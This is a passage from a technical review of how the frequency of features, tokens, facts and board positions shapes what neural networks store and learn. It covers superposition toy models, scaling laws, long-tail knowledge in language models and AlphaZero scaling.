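If the network stores the features in opposite directions, the middle layer holds $x_1-x_2$. The outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which are exactly right unless both features are active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers averages $1/6$, so the two errors together cost $1/3$, and

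$$L_{\text{share}}=\frac{p_1p_2}{3}.$$

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping if $p_1<1-\tfrac34p_2$. When feature 2 is rare, this holds for almost any feature 1 that is not always active. Both losses are nearly proportional to $p_2$, so their ratio barely depends on it. If feature 1 is active on a tenth of inputs, the loss from sharing is about a tenth of the loss from dropping, whether feature 2 appears once in a thousand inputs or once in a million. Optimizing the weights and biases could only lower the loss from sharing, so rarity alone does not make dropping the best choice here.

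Relative importance does affect the comparison. With importances $I_1$ and $I_2$, the cost of sharing becomes $(I_1+I_2)p_1p_2/6$, and for a very rare feature 2 this arrangement beats dropping if

$$p_1<\frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}.$$

If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the two share space only if feature 1 is active on less than 18% of inputs. If feature 2 is a hundredth as important, the limit is about 2%.

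Setting $p_1=p_2$ gives the main boundaries of the phase diagram:

| Importance of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Frequency below which sharing is best | Best arrangement above that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | Feature 1 has the dimension and feature 2 is absent |
| 1 | 57% | Either feature has the dimension |
| 10 | 16% | Feature 2 has the dimension and feature 1 is absent |

The comparison covers only these arrangements. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes another that Tom McGrath found in a version of the model without biases. When two important features are active often enough, the network can merge them into a single direction, so that one is confused with the other.

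The survey also describes a model by Scherlis and colleagues that gives an exact condition for when features share dimensions. The condition depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from occasional large values. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1 when active, has a kurtosis of 180. In this model too, features that are active less often are better suited to sharing.

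Importance and frequency therefore have different effects. Importance multiplies the error on one feature, while frequency also determines how often that feature interferes with others. Most of the 2022 experiments gave all features the same frequency and varied only their importance, so they don't directly test what happens to rare features.

### Features that occur together

The calculation assumed that the two features occur independently. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a more general formula in which the loss from sharing depends on how often both features are active at once. Let $q$ be the probability that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. If their values are independent, the loss from sharing is $qp_2/3$. If feature 1 is always active when feature 2 is, sharing gives no lower loss than dropping feature 2, even if feature 1 is rare. If the two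 never occur together, sharing adds no loss.

This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw when they trained networks on correlated features. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. If the network had room for only one of two such features, it stored their sum and lost the difference. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, every pair merged when the features were active on 25% to 50% of inputs, and none did when they were active on less than about 5%.

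Correlation can also help a network recover features. Shi and colleagues report work by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features helped reconstruct one another, so their overlap was useful rather than harmful. With a tight bottleneck or weight decay, the networks arranged these features in clusters and rings similar to those researchers have found in language models.

For a rare disturbance, the frequency of its features may therefore matter less than which other features occur with them. Suppose a machine has a fault that occurs only at full speed. A network could, with almost no added error, store the fault opposite a feature that occurs only when the machine is at rest, but storing it opposite "full speed" would be no better than ignoring it.

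Sharing space also makes some combinations of features unreadable. If two features in opposite directions are active with equal values, the middle layer holds zero, as if neither were active. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three features spaced evenly around a circle. The network recovers each one perfectly when it occurs alone, but no decoder can distinguish all three together from none. A network can therefore represent every feature of an unusual situation and still fail when those features occur together.

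### When rarity does lead to dropping

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of a single feature. They stored five equally important features in two dimensions, four of them each active on 5% of inputs. When the fifth was equally frequent, the features formed a regular pentagon. As they made the fifth rarer, the other four moved towards it and left it less space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to one in which the other four formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was not represented.

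This result differs from the two-feature calculation because the rare feature has no unpaired feature to share a dimension with. Four features fit into two dimensions as opposite pairs, which interfere only when both members of a pair are active. Adding a fifth pushes the others closer together, so they interfere even when only one feature is active. The added loss depends on how often the common features occur, while the benefit is proportional to the frequency of the rare one. The rare feature's frequency therefore no longer cancels, and if the feature is rare enough, dropping it is best.

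Guo and colleagues studied the same kind of competition in much larger toy models, with 10,000 features of equal importance. On average, 50 features were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some of the features and dropped the rest, even when all of them had the same frequency. They always represented more features than they had dimensions, and the represented fraction rose with width until no feature was missing. The width at which this happens grows as

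$$m^*\sim \bar E\,\log\frac{n}{\bar E},$$

where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features. The formula comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes its output to noise from all the other active features, which is greater when more features are active and smaller when the network is wider.

The required width depends mostly on how many features are active at once. When all features are equally frequent, $n/\bar E$ is one divided by their frequency. If the number of active features stays the same, features that occur once in a million inputs need only about twice the width of features that occur once in a thousand. A power-law cutoff would require a much larger increase.

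When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, networks still represented them roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. More common features also received more space and less noise. The more uneven the frequencies, the wider a network had to be to represent all the features. However, the analysis covers only moderately uneven frequencies, so it doesn't show how a one-in-a-million feature would fare among features that are thousands of times more common.

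### The best arrangement and the time to reach it

All of these comparisons concern the arrangement with the lowest loss, which training may take a long time to find. In the two-feature model, suppose that the network has learned feature 1, that the biases are zero, and that the weight for feature 2 is $-c$, with $c$ small. The expected loss is then approximately

$$\frac{p_2}{3}-\frac{(2-3p_1)\,p_2\,c^2}{3}.$$

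Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, $c$ grows exponentially at the rate $\tfrac23\eta\,p_2(2-3p_1)$. Because $p_2$ doesn't cancel here, a feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to grow by the same factor, even though the final arrangement is equally worthwhile. If $p_1$ is above two-thirds, $c$ shrinks back to zero, and the network stays in the worse arrangement because every small step towards sharing raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues also found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another.

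Superposition can sometimes stop a feature's frequency from affecting how fast it is learned. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law. When every feature had its own dimension, plain gradient descent learned the features in order of frequency, and the loss fell with the same exponent as the quanta model predicts for training steps. In narrower networks, which had to store features in overlapping directions, the losses on individual features fell together. The total loss in these networks fell roughly as $1/t$ during the middle of training, where $t$ is training time. Without superposition, it fell only as about $t^{-0.09}$ for the slowest of the frequency distributions the paper highlights. The narrow networks later levelled off at a higher loss because they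 had less capacity.

The set-up makes this result more likely. Chen and colleagues assigned each feature a random direction of equal length and kept the directions fixed, so the network couldn't drop a rare feature or shrink its direction. In the simplest version, the task was to copy every feature, so what the network learned from common features also worked for rare ones. A disturbance that needs its own response would benefit less from this sharing.

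### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested how the frequencies of features affect the loss. They gave all features equal importance, let their frequencies fall with rank in various ways, and measured the loss in networks of different widths. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With positive weight decay, most networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. When they reversed weight decay so that it pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1, the networks represented all features, which they call strong superposition.

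Weight decay makes a feature's rarity matter in a way that it doesn't in the two-feature calculation. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to its frequency, but weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of frequency. A rare feature may therefore lose its direction even if it is worth storing. Adam-type optimizers, which Liu and colleagues used, should weaken this effect because they partly equalize the sizes of the updates.

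Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. If it represents the $r$ most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others, then

$$L=\langle v^2\rangle\sum_{i>r}p_i ,$$

where $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the mean square of an active feature's value. The measured losses were close to this sum. As in the quanta model, the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$ if frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and $r$ equals the width. With frequencies that didn't follow a power law, the loss didn't either.

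Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. When many directions share $m$ dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$. The loss should therefore fall as $1/m$, regardless of how often each feature appears. In networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline. Networks with stronger superposition also had lower losses than others of the same width.

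Common and rare features are represented differently, which the average loss doesn't show. Perfectly even arrangements can hold at most about $m^2/2$ directions. In the trained networks, the number of strongly represented features, those with a length above 1, was also close to $m^2/2$ until it reached the total number of features. These were mostly the most frequent features. The rest had shorter directions that overlapped more. In some networks, the average squared overlap among these was close to 1 and hardly fell as the networks got wider. An overlap of 1 means that two features have the same direction, so the network can't tell them apart. A rare feature can therefore have a direction long enough to count as represented and still be unreadable.

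There is thus a gradual boundary at about rank $m^2/2$ rather than a cutoff at rank $m$. For a network with 1,000 dimensions, this moves the boundary from the 1,000th feature to the 500,000th, which is about 11,000 times rarer if $\alpha=0.5$.

The frequencies matter again when they fall steeply. The measured exponents matched the larger of 1 and $2\alpha$, so the $1/m$ law holds only up to about $\alpha=0.5$. In steeper cases, the loss seems to come mainly from the rare, crowded features beyond the boundary. Liu and colleagues could explain each exponent separately but could not derive where one replaces the other.

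### Evidence from open language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and looked at each model's final matrix, which has one vector per token. Every token's vector had substantial length, even though the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the models have dimensions. The mean squared overlap between the vectors' directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. Across models and test sets, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$.

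This is good evidence that language models don't simply drop rare tokens from that matrix, but weaker evidence about rare features in general. A vocabulary is small enough for these models to give every token a nearly separate direction, since even 1,000 dimensions allow about 500,000 such directions. Models might represent a much larger number of concepts, facts and situations.

A token's direction may also have a substantial length because language models have to assign a low probability to each token that doesn't come next. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may favour directions that point away from those of other tokens. A rare token's direction may then help the model avoid predicting that token, even if the model hasn't learned when to predict it.

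Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the final matrix, but point out that the data don't show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Liu and colleagues themselves expect part of the loss to come from processing in earlier layers. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

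### Storing a feature and computing with it

If networks can store nearly all features, it is harder to explain why the small networks in the controlled tests never learned the rare tasks. Part of the reason, in the regression tasks of Huang and colleagues, is that every feature had a nonzero value on every input, even when the current task didn't need it. Features that could have shared space were therefore always active together, which corresponds to $p_1=1$ in the two-feature calculation, where sharing has no benefit. The tasks were rare only in the sense that the network seldom had to use their features, and that doesn't reduce interference.

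Storing a feature is different from using it to compute something new. In the toy models described so far, the network only has to reproduce its input. A network that responds to a disturbance has to combine several features to detect it and then change its output, which requires neurons and parameters as well as a spare direction.

Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, define a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network of this kind to output the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons, although the obvious method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several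 at once, starting with the less important features. In one pattern, two features shared a neuron but only one of them suffered much interference, and another neuron cancelled most of it.

Computing features can require a much wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. Storing $d$ such features takes a width that grows as $\log d$. If a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision must be able, with suitable parameters, to compute any ordered list of $d$ new features, each on when a particular pair of inputs is on, its width must grow at least as $\sqrt{d\log d}$. Leaving out constant factors, a million features need a width of about 14 for storage and about 3,700 for computation. The bound applies to networks that must be able to handle every such list,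 so a network for one particular list may need less.

Whether training finds a shared computation also depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network reached a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's design had added a mixture of the inputs to the task, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixture.

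In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. With squared error, the network again learned half of the features and dropped the other half. When they raised each error to the fourth power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. On the fourth-power loss, a network that handled half of the features perfectly did about 28 times worse than this one, or 26 times worse if it also added a constant to the outputs for the missing features.

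The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, relative to small ones, than squared error does. With squared error, being wrong by 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as being wrong by 0.1 on 100 features. With the fourth power, it adds as much as being wrong by 0.1 on 10,000 features, so the loss favors small errors on many features much more strongly over ignoring some of them. Squared error was enough to make the copying networks share space, but not this computing network. Shi and colleagues caution that this is one task and one architecture, so the result may not apply to computation in general.

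Being able to read a feature from a network also doesn't prove that the network has learned to use it. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues proved that a well-chosen readout can tell whether any two input features are both on, even in suitable random networks that haven't been trained. To find out whether a network relies on such a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

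The distinction may also explain part of the sharp threshold that Gu and colleagues found for facts. A network can have a direction for a person's name and one for every possible birth date, but lack the parameters that link the name to the correct date. Strong superposition lets the directions share space, so they take up little capacity, but each link still needs parameters that the network could use to learn something else. Similarly, a network might represent all the signs of a rare disturbance without having learned how to respond to it.

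## Observations of trained language models and game-playing networks

In the controlled tests, researchers chose how often each task appeared, but studies of models trained on ordinary text have to estimate how often skills and facts appear, usually by counting words or documents. These studies cover knowledge that people use, and most find that models do better on skills and facts that appear often. Common skills and facts also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, so it is harder to tell what causes the difference in performance than it is in the controlled tests.

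### Losses on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of quanta in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million held-out tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. Across the six smaller models, the mean loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the trend.

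Within training runs, the loss fell as a power law in the number of steps, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. The quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.077 if $\alpha$ is 0.083, so the networks improved more slowly than predicted. Running out of capacity would also slow a network's improvement, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against the quanta model.

In the simplest version of the quanta model, each token relies on one quantum, and its loss is either high or low. Losses on multitask sparse parity split into these two groups, but losses in the Pythia models did not. Values near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but these tokens contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning the models had given them a probability of between 0.1% and 3%. These results don't refute the quanta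 model, because some tokens are unpredictable for any model and different skills may reduce loss by different amounts, but they mean that we can't count a model's missing skills by counting its high-loss tokens.

The loss dropped abruptly at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the abrupt cases monogenic and the gradual ones polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. A smooth process with no discrete skills (quanta) could also produce a gradual curve. The abrupt drops could be noise, since there was only one training run for each size. The case for discrete skills would be stronger if several runs with different initial weights all showed a drop at the same size.

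### Clustering tokens by gradient

To find the quanta themselves, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by how the model predicts them. The gradient of the loss on a token shows which parameters affect that prediction. If the model uses the same mechanism for two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gives a probability above about 90%, leaving out those it could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.
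2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to a length of 1.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Use spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, to sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters. The main example has 400.

Many of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, so their common factor was the skill of counting up. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token every time, usually for the same reason. The method also worked on a small model trained on children's stories, where one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

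If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law assumed in the quanta model. An exponent of 0.083 for model size implies that use frequency falls with rank to the power $-1.08$. Michaud and colleagues plotted cluster size against rank for many numbers of clusters. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the outer edge of these curves had a slope of about $-1.24$, which is consistent with the prediction because they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

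This is weak support, partly because the margin covers such different predictions. Slopes between $-1.04$ and $-1.44$ correspond to values of $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44, so a tenfold increase in parameters would remove anywhere from 9% to 64% of the avoidable loss, compared with 17% for the measured exponent. The method also gave the wrong answer when Michaud and colleagues tried it on multitask sparse parity, returning a slope of about $-1.1$ when they had set it to $-1.4$.

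The choice of tokens limits the result further. The smallest model already predicted all of them well, so the clusters contain none of the skills that it lacked. A skill needed on fewer than one in 10,000 of the chosen tokens would probably appear at most once, too rarely to be recognized as a cluster. The method also assigns each token to a single cluster, although most tokens seem to depend on several skills. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a slope near $-1$, whether or not a network learns quanta. Within most clusters the predicted token is the same, so cluster sizes might have a similar slope for that reason alone.

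### A shared order of skills

Researchers can write tests for skills they already have in mind instead of searching for skills inside a model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that models learn skills in a stable order that reflects how the skills build on one another. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. They combined these into 38 composite tasks, such as translating a word and then converting it to uppercase.

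Researchers tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints during training. A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders of emergence averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changes of case, word forms and then translation. Multi-step arithmetic came late.

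The agreement depends on how the researchers define emergence. When they used 80% of each model's own best accuracy as the threshold, the mean correlation fell to 0.50, and the lowest was 0.08. They note that a weak model can reach a relative threshold early without being good at the task. But fixed thresholds may exaggerate the agreement. The researchers put all the tasks a model never mastered into one group at the end of its order, so when two models failed at the same hard tasks, this counted as agreement about when those tasks emerge.

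Composition explains part of the order. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. It came before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order of the three tasks were random and had no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time. However, the scoring makes this result more likely. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right 72% of the time. It would pass the 80% threshold on both components but not on the composite, even if learning one step did not help it learn the other.

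Frequency could explain the order just as well. The researchers didn't measure how often the tasks occur in the training text, but copying is useful almost everywhere, while reversed French translations in capital letters are very rare. The order was similar even for models with quite different training data, with a correlation of 0.87 between Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. But different corpora can still have similar frequencies. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in each of five large text collections were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The rank correlations between collections were 0.87 to 0.97.

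The researchers also predicted the accuracy curves of composite tasks from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This result doesn't separate demand from conditional complexity either, since tasks with similar representations may also have similar frequencies. Minniti and colleagues could separate the two in their parity experiments because they set the frequencies of parent and child tasks themselves.

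### When models learn words

Words are easier to count than skills. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked how four small language models learned 611 words that children tend to learn early. Two of the models were transformers and two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, which is its cross-entropy loss in bits, averaged over up to 512 held-out uses. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the value for random guessing to the model's lowest value.

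The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, compared with 1% for children. Adding word length, sentence length, part of speech and concreteness to frequency barely improved the predictions for the models. These properties overlap with frequency, because common words tend to be shorter (a correlation of $-0.49$) and less concrete ($-0.64$). The direction of each property's effect nevertheless stayed the same when Chang and Bergen removed the part that frequency explained. For example, longer words were learned slightly earlier than shorter ones of the same frequency, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings.

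An effect this large comes partly from how they measured learning. Early in training, all four models went through a phase of predicting words roughly in proportion to their overall frequency, whatever the context, which gives common words a low surprisal. For "for" in one of the models, random guessing gave a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the best value was 4.4 bits, so the halfway mark was 9.65 bits. A model that predicts from overall frequencies alone passes this mark for any word that makes up more than about one in 800 tokens, as "for" does, without having learned anything about where the word belongs. For "lollipop", the same phase made the surprisal worse than random guessing, so the model had to use context to reach the halfway mark.

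Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, tested how much the result depends on the measure. They trained GPT-2 models on up to about 600 million words and tracked the probability of a word both where it occurred and where it did not. They considered a word learned when its curve stopped changing much. On their largest data set, these were the shares of variation that frequency explained by itself:

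| What they tracked for each word | Variation explained by frequency |
|---|---|
| Surprisal where the word occurs | 61% |
| Surprisal where a different word occurs | 6% |
| Difference from a much larger model where the word occurs | 57% |
| Difference from a much larger model where a different word occurs | 1% |

Frequency therefore predicts when a model learns to expect a word, but not when it learns to rule one out. For the words that Ficarra and colleagues inspected closely, surprisal in contexts where the word did not belong settled late in training and at about the same time for every word. This left little variation for frequency to explain, which may account for part of the contrast.

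In their regressions for surprisal where the word occurs, the four other properties together explained 39% of the variation when frequency was left out, but adding them to frequency raised the explained share only from 61.4% to 61.6%. Frequency could therefore predict almost everything that these properties could. When properties overlap this much, statistical controls can show that frequency is the better predictor, but not how much each property contributes to learning.

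### Facts in the long tail

A model can fail at a rare fact because the fact appeared too rarely in its training data or because rare facts are harder. To help separate these explanations, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with 10,000. The counts are approximate. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

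The model needed text that connected the two names in a question, not just text that mentioned a famous person or place. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither name's own frequency predicted accuracy.

To check whether questions about rare facts are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts, while the models had done worst on them. When the models also received the right paragraph from Wikipedia, they too did better on rare facts than on common ones, so they could read well enough to answer the questions but lacked the facts. This control rules out harder questions as the explanation, but a fact that is easy to read may still be hard to memorize, for example because it contains an unusual name.

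The strongest evidence comes from retraining. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions' difficulty can't explain the drop. However, the deletion removed about 30% of the training text, which made the second model slightly worse in general. It also removed all of the relevant documents at once, so the experiment doesn't show how accuracy would change if a fact appeared half as often.

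Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters. The estimate is for larger versions of the same model trained on the same text, so it doesn't apply to newer models, which learn from far more text and in different ways.

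Tests of later models found the same pattern. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted people, places and works into popular, middling and obscure groups, and the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2 fell from each group to the next. Accuracy depended little on how common the type of relation was, such as authorship or birthplace. This fits the controlled tests, in which models needed separate examples of each fact. In a 2026 study by Smith and colleagues, topic frequency and model size still predicted how often language models invented references.

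### Frequency and linear representations

Frequency may also affect how a model stores what it knows. In some models, a single linear transformation turns the internal representation of any country into that of its capital, but other relations have no such simple form. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines whether frequency explains the difference.

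The researchers studied about two dozen relations, such as a company's chief executive or the instrument a musician plays, in three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each relation, they estimated one transformation from eight examples and used it to edit the model's representations. For example, they edited the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of edits that worked, which they call causality, measures how well the transformation captures what the model does. For the OLMo models, they counted how often the two terms in each fact appeared in the same training sequence, at eight points during training.

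The more often the two names had appeared together, the better the edits worked, with a correlation of 0.82. The frequencies of the individual names were weaker predictors, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. Once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough on average, more than 90% of the edits worked:

| Model | Average number of joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | About 1,000 |
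| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | About 4,000 |

Within a model, the threshold was about the same early and late in training. A thousand appearances is one per 41 million tokens over the first 41 billion tokens, but one per 2 billion over the full 2 trillion. The number of examples therefore mattered more than their frequency. This matches the quanta model's assumption for training limited by data, with $\tau$ at about 1,000 for the larger OLMo model. The smaller model needed more examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

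A model may still know a relation that falls below the threshold. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five solved examples, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Yet only 44% of the edits worked for this relation. The model must have used some method that the transformation didn't capture, which Merullo and colleagues do not identify. Researchers who look only for linear structure could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks rare knowledge.

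The link is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use how well the transformations worked in OLMo to build a predictor of how often a name appears in training text. On GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of names, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 when based on the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

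### Board positions in AlphaZero

Frequent things in language are often also easy, so explanations based on frequency and on ease predict the same learning order, but in some board games they predict opposite orders. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. The network estimates who will win from each position and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these estimates and suggestions to choose a move.

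Every game of Connect Four starts from the same empty board and then branches, so early positions come up often while most later ones are rare. The frequency of a position fell as a power of its rank, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0. Even random play produced a power law, so the pattern comes mainly from the rules and not from strategy. In the quanta model, this exponent is $\alpha+1$, so $\alpha$ would be zero or negative and the model's formula for the loss would no longer apply. But Neumann and Gros use positions only as stand-ins for quanta, because the skills that a network learns are hard to identify.

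A program that solves Connect Four exactly provided the true outcome of each position. The networks' estimates became steadily less accurate as positions became rarer, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Yet the solver needed less time for rarer positions, which tend to come late in the game, when fewer moves remain. Its time fell roughly exponentially with frequency rank, counted from the most common position. This is good evidence that networks don't do better on frequent inputs merely because those are simpler. It isn't conclusive, since a position that takes a long search to solve may still be easy for a network to memorize. The error also rose smoothly with rank, without the sharp step between learned and unlearned positions that the quanta model predicts.

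Neumann and Gros tested whether the distribution of positions affects scaling by making the choice of moves in test games more or less random. This changed both how often each position arose and the exponent relating playing strength to network size. The effect appeared at settings where the extra randomness didn't make good moves less likely. The result shows that performance depends on which positions come up, but because they changed only the test games, it doesn't show that training frequency determines what a network learns first.

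In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. This can happen when many frequent positions matter little to winning. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so different games often reach the same small set of endings. These endings are easy, because the search can find the best move with almost no help from the network.

In Oware, the most frequent positions are openings, but among positions ranked below about the hundredth in frequency, more than 80% come from late in the game. Small networks predicted the openings well, but their error rose by up to a factor of ten at the ranks where late positions became the majority. Larger networks predicted late positions better and openings worse. During training, the largest network first improved on openings and then got worse at them, while it kept improving on late positions. The larger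 networks used their extra capacity on late positions, which contribute to the training loss but hardly affect who wins.

The quanta model can explain why only larger networks learned the endings, but not why these networks lost accuracy on the openings, which are more frequent. Neumann and Gros suggest that AlphaZero's training might make the network forget openings more easily than endings. As the network's play improves, the likely outcome of an opening changes, so what it learned earlier becomes outdated, whereas the outcome of a late position is nearly settled. This remains a hypothesis, and the larger networks still lost accuracy on the openings when Neumann and Gros removed all late positions from the training data.

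Designers can also change the training frequencies. Neumann and Gros cite chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained some networks on positions as often as they occur in human games and others on all positions equally often. The networks trained on all positions equally often solved chess puzzles better. Puzzles tend to involve unusual positions, so training at the frequencies of human games may give a network too few examples of them.

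### Separating frequency from what goes with it

Variety of wording, like difficulty, varies with frequency. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents is worded in many different ways, which may teach the model to recognize it in a new question. A fact that appears in only ten documents has far less variety, and some of those documents may be copies. Counts of words or documents don't separate the number of examples from their variety.

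Common facts and skills are also better connected to other knowledge, which can make frequency look more important than it is. For example, a model that has read a lot about medieval Italian poetry could guess that Dante came from Florence without having stored the fact. Frequency can also look less important than it is, because a model may need few examples to learn a rare skill that combines common ones.

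Each of the following designs removes some of these confounds:

| Design | What it keeps the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for other properties, as Chang and Bergen did | Properties the researchers measured, such as word length | Anything they didn't measure |
| Following one relation through training, as Merullo and colleagues did | The relation and its difficulty | The model improves in other ways too |
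| Deleting documents and retraining, as Kandpal and colleagues did | The questions and their difficulty | Variety and related facts disappear with the documents |
| Reassigning frequencies among tasks, as Minniti and colleagues did | The set of tasks | The tasks are artificial |
| Inserting a new task at several frequencies, as Huang and colleagues did in OLMo | The task and the rest of the text | The task has few links to other knowledge |

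Mostly the same facts are common in each of the training collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared, so comparing models trained on them does little to show how learning a given fact depends on its frequency. Researchers could measure the effect of varied wording by inserting each fact into the training data the same number of times, with a single wording for some facts and many wordings for others.

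Inserted tasks give the cleanest estimate of the effect of frequency, but the skills they test are unusual. The numbers that Huang and colleagues assigned to random tokens had no connection to anything else in the text, so nothing the model already knew could help it learn them. A natural disturbance usually shares some of its signs, and perhaps part of the right response, with common situations, so a model might need fewer examples to learn it than it needed for the inserted tasks. But if the disturbance looks like a common situation and calls for a different response, what the model already knows could make the right response harder to learn.

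## Rare features in sparse autoencoders

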